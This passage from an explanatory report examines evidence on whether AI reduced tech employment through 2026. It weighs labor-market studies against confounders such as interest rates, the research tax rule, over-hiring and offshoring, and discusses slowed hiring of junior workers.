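A relative decline of 16% does not mean that 16% of these workers lost their jobs. Employment in exposed occupations could have fallen by 16% while other employment stayed level, or fallen by 6% while other employment grew by 12%. The figure also combines layoffs, resignations and reduced hiring.

Several studies found little or no effect on workers as a whole. Bharat Chandar, who also worked on the Stanford study, compared occupations using the government's household survey and found no systematic difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. The Yale Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing and reported in October 2025 that there had been no discernible disruption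 of the broader labor market since ChatGPT's release.

These findings are compatible with Stanford's. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 16%. If employment of older workers does not change, the occupation shrinks by only 1.3%. A decline that small would be hard to detect in a survey of about 60,000 households, few of which include a young developer.

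AI can also increase demand for some exposed work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* cites Johnston and Makridis, who found average gains in employment and total pay in more exposed sectors, but declines where AI could substitute for workers more directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. "Tech worker" is therefore too broad a category for this kind of study, because a developer who builds AI systems and one who writes routine code may both have high exposure scores but very different prospects.

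All of these results use data from before the layoffs in the tally, so they can show whether AI was already affecting employment when 2026 began, but not why Oracle or Block cut jobs that spring.

### Other causes that look like AI

ChatGPT came out in a year when several other things were also starting to hurt tech employment. Any one of them could make jobs exposed to AI decline even if AI had no effect.

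| Other cause | Why it can look like an AI effect |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, which hurt software startups that depended on cheap money |
| Tax treatment of research | From 2022, American companies had to spread deductions for research costs, including many developers' pay, over several years |
| End of the pandemic boom | Companies had hired too many developers and support staff, both highly exposed groups |
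| Offshoring | Work that people do on a computer is easy to move abroad and also easy to expose to AI |

The tax change could be expensive for a small company. Suppose a startup earned $1 million and spent $1 million on developers in the United States. Before 2022 it could deduct the full cost and had no taxable profit. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 that it no longer had. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. Software employment fell further over the following year, when it should have started to recover if the rule had been the main problem. The restored deduction may still help explain why developer postings rose in 2026.

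The Stanford researchers accounted for some of these causes by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company. If higher interest rates make a company cut 10% of every department, the comparison shows no AI effect. The comparison works less well when a cause particularly affects exposed jobs. If a company hired too many developers in 2021 and later cut them, or moved its developers to India, AI would still seem to have had an effect, because the company's less exposed jobs would not have been cut.

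The decline among young workers also remained when the researchers excluded technology companies, and again when they excluded jobs that people can do from home. This makes it less likely that the tax rule, tech over-hiring or offshoring explains the whole result. But results from outside the tech industry are little help in estimating how much of the decline inside it is due to AI.

Offshoring is especially hard to rule out in tech. James and Pendell report that in Gallup's survey, 25% of laid-off workers had worked fully remotely, compared with 13% of people with jobs. Fully remote work is the easiest for employers to move to another country, though AI tools can also be used for this kind of work.

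*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline in these jobs began before employers had ChatGPT. If so, at least some of the later decline probably has a cause other than AI.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) found slower wage growth in occupations more exposed to AI, but part of this pattern predates generative AI. The same analysis for 2015 to 2019 found a link more than half as strong. One likely reason is that exposed jobs pay more, so the same raise in dollars is a smaller percentage increase.

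The same paper found no significant link between exposure and employment growth. As the paper notes, this is consistent with AI first holding down wages and hiring instead of causing layoffs, but it is equally consistent with AI having had no effect on employment.

The age pattern remains the best argument for an AI effect, because AI is good at the routine tasks that companies often give to beginners. But it is not conclusive, since companies under financial pressure often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which also hurts young people most. The Stanford result makes it likely that AI had reduced opportunities for some young workers by 2025. It is much weaker evidence that AI caused experienced workers to lose their jobs in early 2026.

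### Jobs that companies never fill

In July 2026, employers in the information sector hired 68,000 people while 70,000 left, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI led those employers to hire 10% fewer people each month and departures stayed the same, the sector would have about 82,000 fewer jobs after a year than it otherwise would. That reduction would require no additional layoffs and would exceed RationalFX's worldwide tally of tech layoffs for the first quarter.

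Slower hiring could therefore be the larger effect, and the surveys from New York and Israel found it more often than AI layoffs. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a British study that used a different method and also found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. Layoff trackers miss this effect because no employer announces it. The people affected stay longer in education, keep looking or take other work.

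The official data do not yet show a large new drop in hiring at tech companies. Openings in the information sector fell by 39% in the year to July, but hires fell only from 70,000 to 68,000, and the hiring rate was 2.4% in both months. Employers may have advertised fewer jobs but filled a larger share of them. They may also have replaced beginners with experienced people, which would leave total hiring unchanged. The turnover survey does not report hires by age, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

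Even age data would leave the cause uncertain, because companies rarely explain why they did not create a job. Meta is an exception. In April it decided to close 6,000 open roles, equal to about 7% of the 82,000 openings in the American information sector that month, although some of Meta's roles were probably abroad.
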